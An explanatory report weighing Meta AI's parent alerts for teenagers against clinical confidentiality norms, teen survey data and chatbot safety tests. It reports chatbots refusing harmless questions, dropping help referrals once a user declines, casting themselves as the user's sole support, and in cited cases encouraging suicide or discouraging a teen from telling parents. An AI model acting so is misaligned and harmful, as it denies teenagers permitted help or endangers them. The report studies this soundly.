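A competent 15-year-old in England can ask her doctor not to tell her parents, and the doctor should usually respect that, but should still disclose what is necessary to protect her from death or serious harm. The General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* gives adults more control. Doctors should usually accept a competent adult's refusal of disclosure, even if it puts that adult's own life at risk. The principle behind Meta's alerts, that a young person's safety can outweigh her wishes, is therefore well established in medicine.

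### Where clinicians disagree

Most clinicians would involve someone else if a teenager planned to end her life that night. They disagree about whether to do so for self-harm without suicidal intent, or for passive suicidal thoughts, meaning a wish to be dead or not to wake up without any thought of acting on it.

The General Medical Council names self-harm among the behaviours that may justify disclosure, if it puts the young person at risk of serious harm. SimplePractice's *Ethics Consult*, a software company's column for therapists, groups non-suicidal self-injury with recreational drug use and unprotected sex. It treats a teenager who becomes suicidal differently, saying it makes sense to tell parents even before the law would require it.

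*Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* explains why a clinician might hesitate to tell a parent. It warns that breaking confidentiality "cannot be assumed to be beneficial for all involved". Parents who learn of self-injury they knew nothing about may make an unhealthy family situation worse. The paper advises researchers, who see a teenager briefly and do not treat her. A therapist can better prepare the family and deal with the consequences, so the risk may be smaller in therapy. It could well be larger when a company sends a notification and has no further contact with the family.

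When a teenager has passive suicidal thoughts, the decision to tell a parent depends largely on what counts as a threat. AACAP's warning about threats of self-harm does not clearly cover a girl who says she would rather not wake up. The European paediatricians say it is usually safe to monitor a patient who has suicidal thoughts but discloses no plan, provided the doctor follows up within a few days and looks carefully at the patient's family and social life. The SimplePractice column advises therapists to tell parents once an adolescent "becomes suicidal", and some therapists would say that a wish not to wake up already counts.

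*Confidentiality and Disclosure* notes that clinicians can also be legally liable for failing to tell parents about a risk. After a tragedy, parents are likely to argue that they would have acted if they had known. A therapist who tells parents too readily may lose the teenager's trust, but is much less likely to be sued. This probably makes some therapists more likely to tell parents in doubtful cases, and a company that fears lawsuits has a similar incentive.

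### The same remark to a therapist and to Meta AI

Suppose a 15-year-old says she sometimes wishes she would not wake up, but that she has no plan to end her life. The table compares how a therapist following the guidance would respond with what Meta has announced, assuming her account is supervised.

| | Therapist | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for telling a parent | Serious risk. Her remark alone may not meet it, though therapists differ | A clear reference to hurting herself, even if subtle. Ambiguous chats also count |
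| Assessment | Asks about intent, plans, past attempts, alcohol and drugs, and home | Software flags the chat and a person reviews it |
| Warning | Explains the limits at the start, and normally tells her before telling a parent | None announced, either in the chat or before the alert |
| Her part in the decision | Can object, suggest another adult or help decide how to tell her parents | Agreed to supervision. No announced say over a particular alert |
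| What the parent learns | What the parent needs to know to keep her safe | That she may be at risk, with general advice but not her words |
| Follow-up | Sees her again within days, with a plan they have agreed | Helplines and encouragement in the chat. No later check announced |

The therapist would first find out what the girl means. She might be worn out by exams, or grieving, or closer to acting than she first admits. If she has never attempted suicide, has an aunt she talks to and can say what would make the week more bearable, a therapist who takes the European paediatricians' approach would probably see her again in a few days and encourage her to tell her mother in the meantime. A more cautious therapist would call her mother that afternoon, but would tell the girl first. If she had attempted suicide a month ago and was still thinking about it, both therapists would almost certainly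 involve a parent or another responsible adult at once.

If the girl typed the same words to Meta AI, her mother would quite likely receive an alert. Her intent is ambiguous, which is enough for Meta even though she has not clearly referred to hurting herself. Saying she has no plan might not change that. The reviewer can read what she typed, but Meta has not said that the reviewer can ask her anything, or that the chatbot asks the questions a therapist would. The reviewer might therefore have only her two sentences to go on.

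This gives Meta a reasonable argument for its low threshold. A therapist can wait because she has asked the girl about a plan and will see her again on Thursday. A reviewer can do neither, and can only decide whether to send an alert. The therapist can also be wrong. If a girl hides her plan convincingly, the therapist might schedule a follow-up appointment without telling the girl's mother, and in that case Meta's cruder rule would have served the girl better.

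The lack of warning is harder to defend. A clinician's skilled questioning is difficult to reproduce in a chatbot, but Meta could tell a supervised teenager in one sentence that her parent may get an alert if she talks about self-harm. Telling her that an alert is about to go out would need more care, since some teenagers might do something rash before an adult reached them. Clinicians face the same danger and treat it as an exception to their usual practice of telling the teenager first. Giving the teenager more of a say, such as letting her choose which adult to contact, is a matter of product design.

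Meta seems to keep to the minimum necessary by withholding the girl's words, but her mother then cannot tell how urgent the matter is. A therapist could tell the mother that the girl has had some dark thoughts but has no plan, without repeating anything else from the session. Meta has not announced different alerts for different levels of risk, although Ji-yeon Lee, the psychologist it quotes, says the clinicians who reviewed the chatbot's replies considered such levels.

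### How far the comparison holds

As Shae Gardner of LGBT Tech pointed out, a chatbot does not have a therapist's duty of confidentiality. HIPAA covers health plans, most health-care providers and the companies that handle records for them, and a general-purpose chatbot is ordinarily none of these. No licensing board can discipline it. The girl may also have opened Meta AI for help with an essay, without expecting to talk about her feelings as a therapy patient would.

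The General Medical Council's practical argument is that people say less when they expect the listener to repeat it. This doesn't depend on a professional duty, so it could apply to a chatbot as much as to a doctor. But a girl who stops talking to her therapist loses treatment, while one who stops talking to Meta AI loses a referral to a helpline and perhaps the chance that an adult finds out.

Researchers who interview teenagers about self-injury may be a closer parallel to Meta AI than therapists are. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* argues that participants are likely to see these researchers as partly therapeutic because the subject is so personal, even if the researchers think of their own role as brief and unimportant. Participants may therefore feel betrayed if a researcher passes on something they said. The paper offers this as a caution and does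 not measure how often it happens. A teenager could make the same assumption about Meta AI.

Clinics also have a rough counterpart to Meta's reviewers. One patient interviewed by Kafka and colleagues had learned that therapists shared information with "the team", and asked who these people were. The patient thought it very unfair that strangers should know such things. Unlike Meta's reviewers, the team members were clinicians involved in the patient's treatment.

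Most teenagers who tell anyone about self-harm or suicidal thoughts tell a friend. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* cites earlier studies in which 69 to 80% of those who told someone had told a peer, compared with 27% for parents and 10% for mental-health professionals. A friend has no duty of confidence, and most adults would want a 15-year-old who is worried about a friend to tell somebody without first making a clinical assessment. So a low threshold for alerting parents is easier to justify if Meta AI is more like a friend than a therapist. But a good friend would usually warn the teenager before telling a parent.

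Nearly all the Vienna patients accepted exceptions to confidentiality, mostly for extreme or dangerous situations, and one found them useful. This patient had two therapists and knew that one of them talked to the parents. The patient told that therapist things that were too hard to say at home, and told the other everything else. A teenager could use Meta's alerts in the same way, but only if she knew about them.

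## Why do teenagers confide in chatbots, and does it help them?

If parent alerts put some teenagers off confiding in Meta AI, how much they lose depends on how much the chats were helping them. Surveys show that many teenagers talk to chatbots about their feelings, though most would still go to a person first. Researchers have tested how chatbots answer someone who is suicidal, but they don't yet know whether the chats make real teenagers safer.

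### How many teenagers do it

About one in eight young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, according to the best-known estimate. It comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at RAND, Harvard, Brown and other institutions. Much of the same team ran a second survey later in 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer figure, nearly one in five.

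Other surveys cover different ages or ask broader questions. The main ones are the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and, for England and Wales, the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
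| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Mental-health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of everyone asked |
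| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Mental-health support in the past year | 25% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how the survey questions are worded. A girl who has complained to ChatGPT about a row with a friend has discussed a personal problem, but she may not consider it emotional support. Even similar questions can produce different answers. In a survey of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England for the youth charity OnSide, 11% had used a chatbot for mental-health support, according to Particle.news' *Two in Five English Teens Use AI Chatbots for Advice or Company*. That is less than half the Youth Endowment Fund's figure.

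The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% may overstate the growth. The second survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and 12- to 14-year-olds, who are the least likely to use chatbots this way, made up a smaller part of the sample. Regular use barely changed, with between 8 and 9% of all respondents in both surveys asking a chatbot for such advice at least once a month. These figures also include young adults, who do this more than teenagers. In the second survey, about one in ten of those aged 12 to 14 and nearly one in five of those aged 15 to 17 had done it.

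Much less information is available about Meta AI. In autumn 2025, 31% of American teenagers who used chatbots used Meta AI, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). That is 20% of all American teenagers, compared with 59% for ChatGPT, as Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* notes. These figures do not show how many teenagers confide in Meta AI.

### Why a chatbot, and who else knows

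People most often give practical reasons, such as that a chatbot answers at once, at any hour, and usually costs nothing. It also feels anonymous and nonjudgmental. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes several of these attractions in its account of a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health. In a New South Wales poll, 29% of teenagers said they used AI for mental-health support, and AAP's *Young Australians turning to AI for mental health help* (2026) points to the price of professional help. In OnSide's survey, about a fifth of chatbot users said a chatbot was easier to talk to than a person.

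Other reasons involve parents or the authorities. Hannah Kemp of Surgo Health describes a young person who would have to ask her parents about finding a therapist and doesn't want to burden them. Saanvi Arora, a 21-year-old mental-health campaigner, thinks young people like not having to worry that a wrong word will bring the police. Both were explaining other people's behavior, and neither gave a figure. None of these accounts shows how many teenagers choose a chatbot mainly to keep something from their parents, and those teenagers are the most likely to mind an alert.

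Some teenagers' problems come partly from home. According to MindSite News, the heaviest users in Surgo's survey included young people whose parents put them down and others who had experienced violence at home. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenage victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental-health support, compared with 23% of teenagers with no experience of such violence.

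Most young people prefer to talk to a person. When Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among those who rated their happiness at six or lower, 16% chose a chatbot. Teenagers at risk are more likely to be in that group, so the overall 5% probably understates how much chatbots matter to them.

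In the second survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody that they did so. About 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Those who told nobody may still have discussed their mental health with someone without mentioning the chatbot. About three in ten of those who had asked a chatbot for advice had spoken to a clinician about their mental health in the previous six months, compared with 21% of all respondents. So chatbots also attract young people who have access to care. But many teenagers go without it. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 53% of those with a diagnosed mental-health or neurodevelopmental condition were getting no professional help.

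### Meta AI's replies since 2025

Common Sense Media tested Meta AI in August 2025 using accounts with teenage ages. Some testers told the chatbot outright that they were self-harming and got no crisis resources in reply, according to Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*. The resources did appear at other times, so the safeguard was unreliable. The chatbot also refused to answer harmless questions about friendships and growing up. The assessment relies on examples and does not measure how often these failures happened.

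Within days, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources instead (DRG News, 2025). This dealt with the most dangerous replies, but it could have made the other problem worse, since a teenager who finally confides and is refused may not try again.

Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again that autumn, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, the chatbots did better in short exchanges where the user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, but the testers still judged all four unsafe for the full range of young people's mental-health conditions. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the tests took place before the company introduced important safety updates.

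After more than 75 clinicians reviewed its chatbot's replies, Meta announced changes in July 2026 that seem meant to make the chatbot's refusals less abrupt. This is sensible, but Meta has not published how many of the replies the clinicians found appropriate, or whether they rated the revised replies higher.

### How 2026 models respond

Chatbots now reliably recommend outside help in their first reply when a user is explicit about suicide. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a statement about suicide, ranging from a wish never to wake up to an intention to act that day. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in the first reply in 99.7% of them. Nearly three-quarters of first replies also asked about the user's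 safety.

The scripted user then turned down the help up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. It is not obvious which is better. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about the user's safety after the subject changed, whereas the Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

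Five of the chatbots were newer versions of others in the test, and all five stopped suggesting outside help sooner than the older versions did. This matters for teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they don't want to tell another person, as they will probably refuse the first suggestion to seek help. However, the scripted user had no stated age, and the researchers tested the models without the instructions and filters that a company may add to its app.

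*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in conversations closer to those of real teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Another model marked the replies against 22 safety criteria. In about half the conversations, the researchers told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and to put safety first. This cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the rate of failing to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot from 54% to 15%.

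With or without the instruction, the chatbots failed to respond to the risk in 52% of cases where the teenager showed warning signs but did not mention suicide. The rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm also stayed close to 75%. Mock and colleagues looked at the reasoning that some chatbots record before they reply, and found that these chatbots often mentioned a warning sign without treating it as a danger. When they identified a risk in their reasoning but skipped a step such as suggesting outside support, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused.

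These failure rates are high partly because of how the researchers counted. Each scenario had several versions, in which the simulated teenager confided less, declined help or pushed back, and a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version was counted as failing it for the whole scenario. The clinicians who checked a sample of the marking also disagreed fairly often, and no real teenagers checked whether the simulated ones were realistic. So the 52% is a better guide to where chatbots are weak than to how often they would miss a real teenager's hint.

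Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate, 7.5%, with the teenager instruction and a very high reasoning setting. This is encouraging for Meta AI, but the researchers tested the model directly and wrote the instruction themselves. The chatbot inside Instagram has different instructions and may not spend as long on each reply.

Young people's own accounts are less reassuring than the test of first replies. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, only 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had ever given them information about where to get mental-health support. In Surgo's survey, chatbots failed to suggest professional help 41% of the time to people who had come to them with mental-health struggles. Most of these chats were probably not about suicide, and not every complaint calls for a helpline, so the figures are compatible with those of Nepal and colleagues.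 But an unhappy teenager who never mentions suicide may well get no suggestion of where else to find help.

### A first step or a substitute?

The hopeful view is that a chat can lead to help. A girl who has told nobody might type that she wants to hurt herself, and the chatbot might give her a helpline number and encourage her to tell an adult. Even if she ignores both, having put the thought into words may make it easier to say aloud. In Common Sense Media's survey, 40% of young people who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of students aged 18 and over in which 3% of those who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide.

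More worryingly, the chat may comfort a teenager enough that she tells no one else. Zuromski and colleagues warn that a chatbot's empathy and validation may lead young people to believe they are getting adequate help while their symptoms get worse. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. When one user declined a crisis line, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer suggested contacting anyone else. At worst, a chatbot can discourage a teenager from telling his parents, as Zuromski and colleagues say happened to Adam Raine.

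Some of the evidence fits both views. In both surveys by McBain and colleagues, more than 90% of the users found the chatbot's advice at least somewhat helpful, but a teenager could call the advice helpful either because it led her to a counsellor or because it made her feel she didn't need one. Lonely children are more likely to discuss their feelings with AI, perhaps because they have fewer people to tell or because the chats replace time with other people.

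The helpline number may also help less than it seems to. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message, so they might favour people over chatbots. But they also say there isn't enough evidence to show that human text services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

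On this evidence, a teenager who says plainly that she is suicidal will almost certainly get a referral, and often a question about her safety. If she only hints at it, she may get neither. Losing such a chat would probably do her little harm if she was going to tell her mother anyway, but it could do her great harm if she would have told no one but the chatbot.

Researchers would have to follow real teenagers over time to find out which view is right. No one had done this for suicide risk, help-seeking or treatment when Zuromski and colleagues published their review in August 2026. They suggest recruiting teenagers at high risk, for example from a hospital ward, and sending them short surveys several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to. Researchers could match the answers to the teenagers' chats if the teenagers agreed.

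If chats lead teenagers to help, they should be more likely to tell a parent, friend or therapist in the days after one. They should be less likely to do so, and should start treatment later, if chats replace help. A study would have to compare equally bad days, because teenagers may turn to a chatbot when they feel worst. The result could well differ between teenagers who already have a therapist and those who have told nobody, so the study would need enough of both. Companies could answer a simpler question now by publishing how often teenagers use the helpline links they are shown.

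## Would alerts make teenagers stop confiding?

Some teenagers would almost certainly tell Meta AI less if they knew a parent might get an alert, but nobody knows how many. No published study seems to have measured what teenagers do once a chatbot can alert their parents. The nearest evidence comes from clinics, schools and families. Much of it records what teenagers said they would do, and people often act differently from how they predict they will.

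A teenager who wants to avoid an alert can say less or nothing (deterrence), or she can have the same conversation on another service or in words that the software misses (displacement). If she moves to another chatbot, she may still get a helpline number there, but she won't get one if she says nothing.

### Early evidence from chatbots

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), the research closest to this question, reports what adults (parents and experts) thought about when a chatbot should involve a parent. One expert thought no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents, and another warned that automatic alerts could damage trust. But the experts mostly objected to constant oversight. They did not think ordinary sadness or loneliness justified telling a parent, but they made an exception for explicit self-harm or suicidal ideation.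 Parents wanted to be told about more, including sex, drugs and bullying. The experts might well accept an alert about a plain statement of suicidal intent but still object to Meta's rule for ambiguous chats.

Teenagers who discuss AI companions online don't seem preoccupied with privacy. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, and privacy was the risk that both groups discussed least. Some teenagers did mention that an AI used as a therapist offers no clinical confidentiality, or worried that chat logs could become public or be used as training data. These worries concern companies and strangers rather than parents. Teenagers may not care much about privacy, or they may take it for granted until something threatens it. A public forum is also a poor place to find the teenagers who value privacy most.

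Teenagers' attitudes may also depend on the subject. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), adolescents accepted the idea of an AI tool that listens during a routine check-up, but became uncomfortable when the researchers asked about mental health, sexual health and drug use. One said that talking about such things face to face was already hard and that an AI listening in would make it harder. Adolescents also worried about who could access what the tool recorded.

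*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) covers users' reactions to age restrictions on companion chatbots, which are built to act as a friend or partner. Some users thought the restrictions were too broad because they also removed emotional support. The restrictions changed how users saw their privacy and whether they felt free to choose to stay on the platform. These reactions make it plausible that alerts would change behavior too, but the paper doesn't show how often.

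To find out, Meta could compare how often supervised and unsupervised teenagers mentioned self-harm to Meta AI before and after 16 July, in the four launch countries and elsewhere. If mentions fell only among supervised teenagers in the launch countries, the alerts would be the most likely reason. The comparison could not separate teenagers who stopped mentioning self-harm from those who switched to coded wording, but it would give a rough estimate of the two effects combined. Meta has not announced any such comparison.

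### What teenagers say they would tell a doctor

The best-designed experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997), is almost 30 years old. It randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised conditional confidentiality in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell that doctor and whether they would go back.

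Promising students confidentiality, whether complete or conditional, made them more willing to talk. Among those who heard a promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. Students who heard a promise were also more willing to seek care again (67% compared with 53%). 72% of students promised complete confidentiality were willing to return, compared with 62% of those given the conditional promise.

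These differences are real but fairly modest. More than half the students would have held back sensitive information even after a promise. The doctor who promised confidentiality with exceptions did no worse than the doctor who said nothing about it, and did nine percentage points better on return visits, though that gap could be chance because the groups had fewer than 200 students each. This is mildly encouraging for warning teenagers about alerts, but the doctor in the recording gave a promise along with the warning. A warning from Meta without a promise might well deter more teenagers from confiding.

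The students were also imagining a visit, and most had presumably never had to decide whether to tell a doctor that they wanted to die. In an earlier survey of 1,295 Massachusetts students, *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), 58% had a health concern they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would forgo care in some situations for that reason. 69% had a concern they wanted to keep from friends and classmates.

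Sexual health research comes closer to measuring a real choice because it surveys girls who are already at a clinic. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (Reddy et al., 2002) asked girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents about requests for prescribed contraceptives. Of the 950 who replied, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

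Campaigners could easily misuse that 59%, because it counts girls who would never come back together with girls who would give up a single service. But 11% of the girls in the same survey said they would drop or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, although they were told that parents would hear only about contraceptives. That should worry anyone designing an alert, because it suggests that a rule about one subject can put some girls off seeking help with another.

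The same could happen with Meta AI. A boy who hears that "Meta tells your parents" may not know that the alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, and may stop mentioning the bullying that is making him miserable. Teenagers are often unsure of such limits. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004) describes a small study in which researchers read high school students a statement of conditional confidentiality. Afterwards, 62% still believed a doctor would tell parents about a diagnosis of a sexually transmitted disease.

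In the Wisconsin survey, 99% of the girls said they would go on having sex, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation, an American women's rights group. Notifying parents would therefore have cut off care that the girls still needed. Similarly, a teenager who stops typing about suicidal thoughts to Meta AI presumably still has them.

Other surveys are less discouraging. In the three that Jones and Boonstra review, between 52% and 77% of girls said they would keep visiting the clinic even if their parents were notified. A later survey of 1,526 girls in 33 states, reported by the medical news site MDedge, found that most would keep using the clinic or turn to over-the-counter contraceptives.

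However, many of these girls' parents already knew. In several of the studies that Jones and Boonstra cover, about half did. In surveys from the late 1970s, only 9 to 18% of all the girls had parents who did not yet know and said they would carry on anyway. If about half the girls had parents who did not know, then between a fifth and a little over a third of that half would have carried on. This rough estimate combines different studies, but it suggests that an average can hide a much stronger effect on teenagers who are keeping something from their parents. Those are also the teenagers whose parents would learn something new from an alert.

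### What teenagers actually did

Very few studies have measured how behavior changed when the rules on telling parents changed. Jones and Boonstra describe two, including one from Connecticut, where minors needed a parent's consent for an HIV test until October 1992. In the year after the state dropped the requirement, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and their tests by 104%, while testing among 18- to 22-year-olds fell. If the new law caused the whole increase, the old one had been preventing about 31% of minors' visits and half of their tests.

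In April 1998, McHenry County in Illinois began requiring parental consent for prescription contraception at its only public health clinic. Over the next two years, the proportion of births to women under 19 rose there while it fell in similar counties nearby. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single county, where something else could have changed at the same time, but it fits what girls say in surveys.

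Both cases involved parental consent, which a parent can refuse. Meta's alert goes out after the teenager has already had the conversation, so it should be less of a deterrent. But a teenager gives up much less by closing a chat window than by forgoing an HIV test, so a weaker deterrent may be enough to stop them confiding.

*Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites research with 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8% reported suicidal thoughts when researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% did when researchers said they would share information with parents. At face value, the warning about parents reduced reports by seven-eighths. The figures seem to come from *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003).

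There are good reasons not to take it at face value. *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students* very probably describes the same project. The researchers were already enrolling young people in a trial when they noticed that a small number had answered yes to a question about suicidal ideation. The ethics boards overseeing the trial decided that the team had to break confidentiality, and the team rewrote the consent form to say so. Reports of suicidal ideation then fell significantly. Because the form changed during enrollment, the teenagers were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and those who saw the second may have differed from those who saw the first. Some who would have answered yes may not have joined the trial.

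Teenagers also gain nothing by answering yes to a survey question about suicide, while a teenager who tells a chatbot the same thing wants an answer and may accept some risk to get one. I expect the effect on chats to be well short of seven in eight. Still, this is the only one of these results that compares what teenagers disclosed about suicide with and without a warning about parents.

### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

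Teenagers who have had treatment give much the same reason for holding back. Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, used Instagram advertisements to recruit more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17. All had received mental-health treatment and had a history of self-injury, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. On average, they rated their honesty about these things with doctors and therapists as, at best, between "a little bit" and "somewhat". With both, the barrier they chose most often was worry that the professional would tell their parents. Fear of hospital, shame and not wanting to worry their parents were also common.

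They were most honest about self-injury without suicidal intent, less honest about suicidal thoughts and least honest about suicide attempts. If teenagers treat a chatbot the same way, those in most danger will be more likely than others to stop confiding in it.

Fox and colleagues also asked what happened after a therapist had told a parent. Teenagers whose therapists had only ever told parents without permission, or forced the teenager to tell them, were the most likely to report later hiding or lying about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. They also rated themselves least likely to tell a therapist in future. Many of those whose therapists had always told parents with the teenager's permission or help said the experience had made them more open in therapy. A parent alert is closer to telling parents without permission, because Meta has not announced that it will ask the teenager first.

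These results rely on memory and self-report, and only 64 teenagers were in the group with purely forced experiences. Teenagers who were already wary of therapists may also have been more likely to have a disclosure go badly. Of those who gave their background, 95% were female at birth and only 13% were heterosexual, so the sample is far from typical. Its advantage is that nobody needed a parent's permission to take part. *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, a Washington State study that did require permission, acknowledges that teenagers hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents may have stayed away. Studies that require permission therefore probably underestimate how often teenagers are deterred from confiding.

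A survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy supports the same conclusion. According to Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts, most often because they were concerned that the clinician would not keep this confidential. Those who had told their clinician were more likely to describe a good working relationship.

*Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* found less concealment. Of 100 adolescent inpatients, 75% had told someone about suicidal thoughts, and nearly 84% of those who had attempted suicide had told someone about it. But these teenagers were in hospital, perhaps often because someone had found out, and the sample excludes those who told nobody and were never admitted.

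### Monitoring at school and at home

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils type, so their pupils have more experience of this kind of surveillance than most. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) surveyed 420 high school students in 2021 (*Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides*, 2021). Sixty percent said they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew someone might be monitoring them (THE Journal, *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression*, 2021). A year later the figure was about half, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for (Education Week, 2022). Among students with a learning difference or physical disability, more than six in ten were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts (CDT, *Hidden Harms*, 2022).

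Self-censorship of this kind isn't always a loss, since it includes pupils who decide not to insult a teacher in a shared document. The surveys don't show how many pupils kept quiet about suicidal thoughts, or whether they told someone else instead. The organisation also campaigns against much of this monitoring, although some of its own survey results support the case for it.

In CDT's 2022 survey of 400 students, 66% were comfortable with schools monitoring pupils to spot a possible mental-health crisis, and only 29% thought it unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide. Many of the same teenagers may therefore accept monitoring in principle and still be careful about what they type. Their acceptance also depended on who was looking and when. While 68% were comfortable with a school counsellor reviewing what the software flagged, only 35% were comfortable with the software company's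 staff doing so. Just 29% were comfortable with monitoring of their personal devices at all hours. Meta's system is closer to the versions that students liked least, since a company's reviewer reads the chat and the alerts apply at any time of day.

Parents noticed the effect too. In interviews for CDT (2023), they described monitoring as chilling pupils' speech and damaging relationships with teachers and administrators.

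The main finding of research on parental monitoring is that parents learn most from what teenagers choose to tell them. The psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr argued this in 2000, when they found that teenagers' willingness to talk explained more of what parents knew than parents' efforts to keep track of them did. Researchers had long assumed that well-informed parents were good at keeping track of their children. If an alert makes a teenager less willing to talk at home, the parent could learn one fact from it but hear less from the teenager, who is the better source.

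Later researchers have separated keeping a secret from simply not mentioning something. MDedge reports that the psychologist Loes Keijsers found that children with more secrets at 13 tended to be more aggressive in later years. Tom Frijns, who analyzed the data separately, found that secrecy predicted behavioral and emotional problems, and that how much teenagers disclosed did not improve the prediction once he took secrecy into account.

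Supporters of alerts could cite this research because an alert breaks a secret that may be doing harm. Critics could cite it too, because teenagers might respond by guarding their secrets more carefully. The research does not settle which side is right. Troubled teenagers may simply have more to hide, and no company revealed a teenager's secret in these studies. The research does suggest that parents should care about more than whether they receive the information. In another survey by the CDT, 38% of students agreed that they found it easier to talk to AI than to their parents, and some of them may have no other outlet if they stop confiding in AI.

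### Moving the conversation elsewhere

The youth researcher Shauna Pomerantz, quoted by CTV News, expects teenagers to use coded wording. They may not foresee that a phrase obscure enough to get past Meta's software could also get past the chatbot. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots often miss warning signs when users don't mention suicide. A teenager who disguises what she means could therefore avoid the alert but also not be given the helpline number.

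In that respect, she would do better to say it plainly to ChatGPT, which would very probably recommend outside help too. Her parents wouldn't find out unless they had also linked accounts there, but without Meta's alerts they wouldn't have found out anyway.

Alerts could drive a teenager to a less safe chatbot. In the Reddit posts that *What Parents Can See* draws on, one teenager described an AI used as a therapist that told its user they had no worth, and a parent had found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a user told a companion chatbot that they were underage, and it continued its unwanted sexual behavior. If alerts push even a small number of suicidal teenagers from a mainstream chatbot to one like these, the harm could be considerable.

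A teenager could try to avoid the alerts without leaving Meta's apps. She could refuse supervision, which would also take away the parent's time limits and topic insights. She could also open a second account that no parent knows about, or try WhatsApp, which the alerts may not cover.

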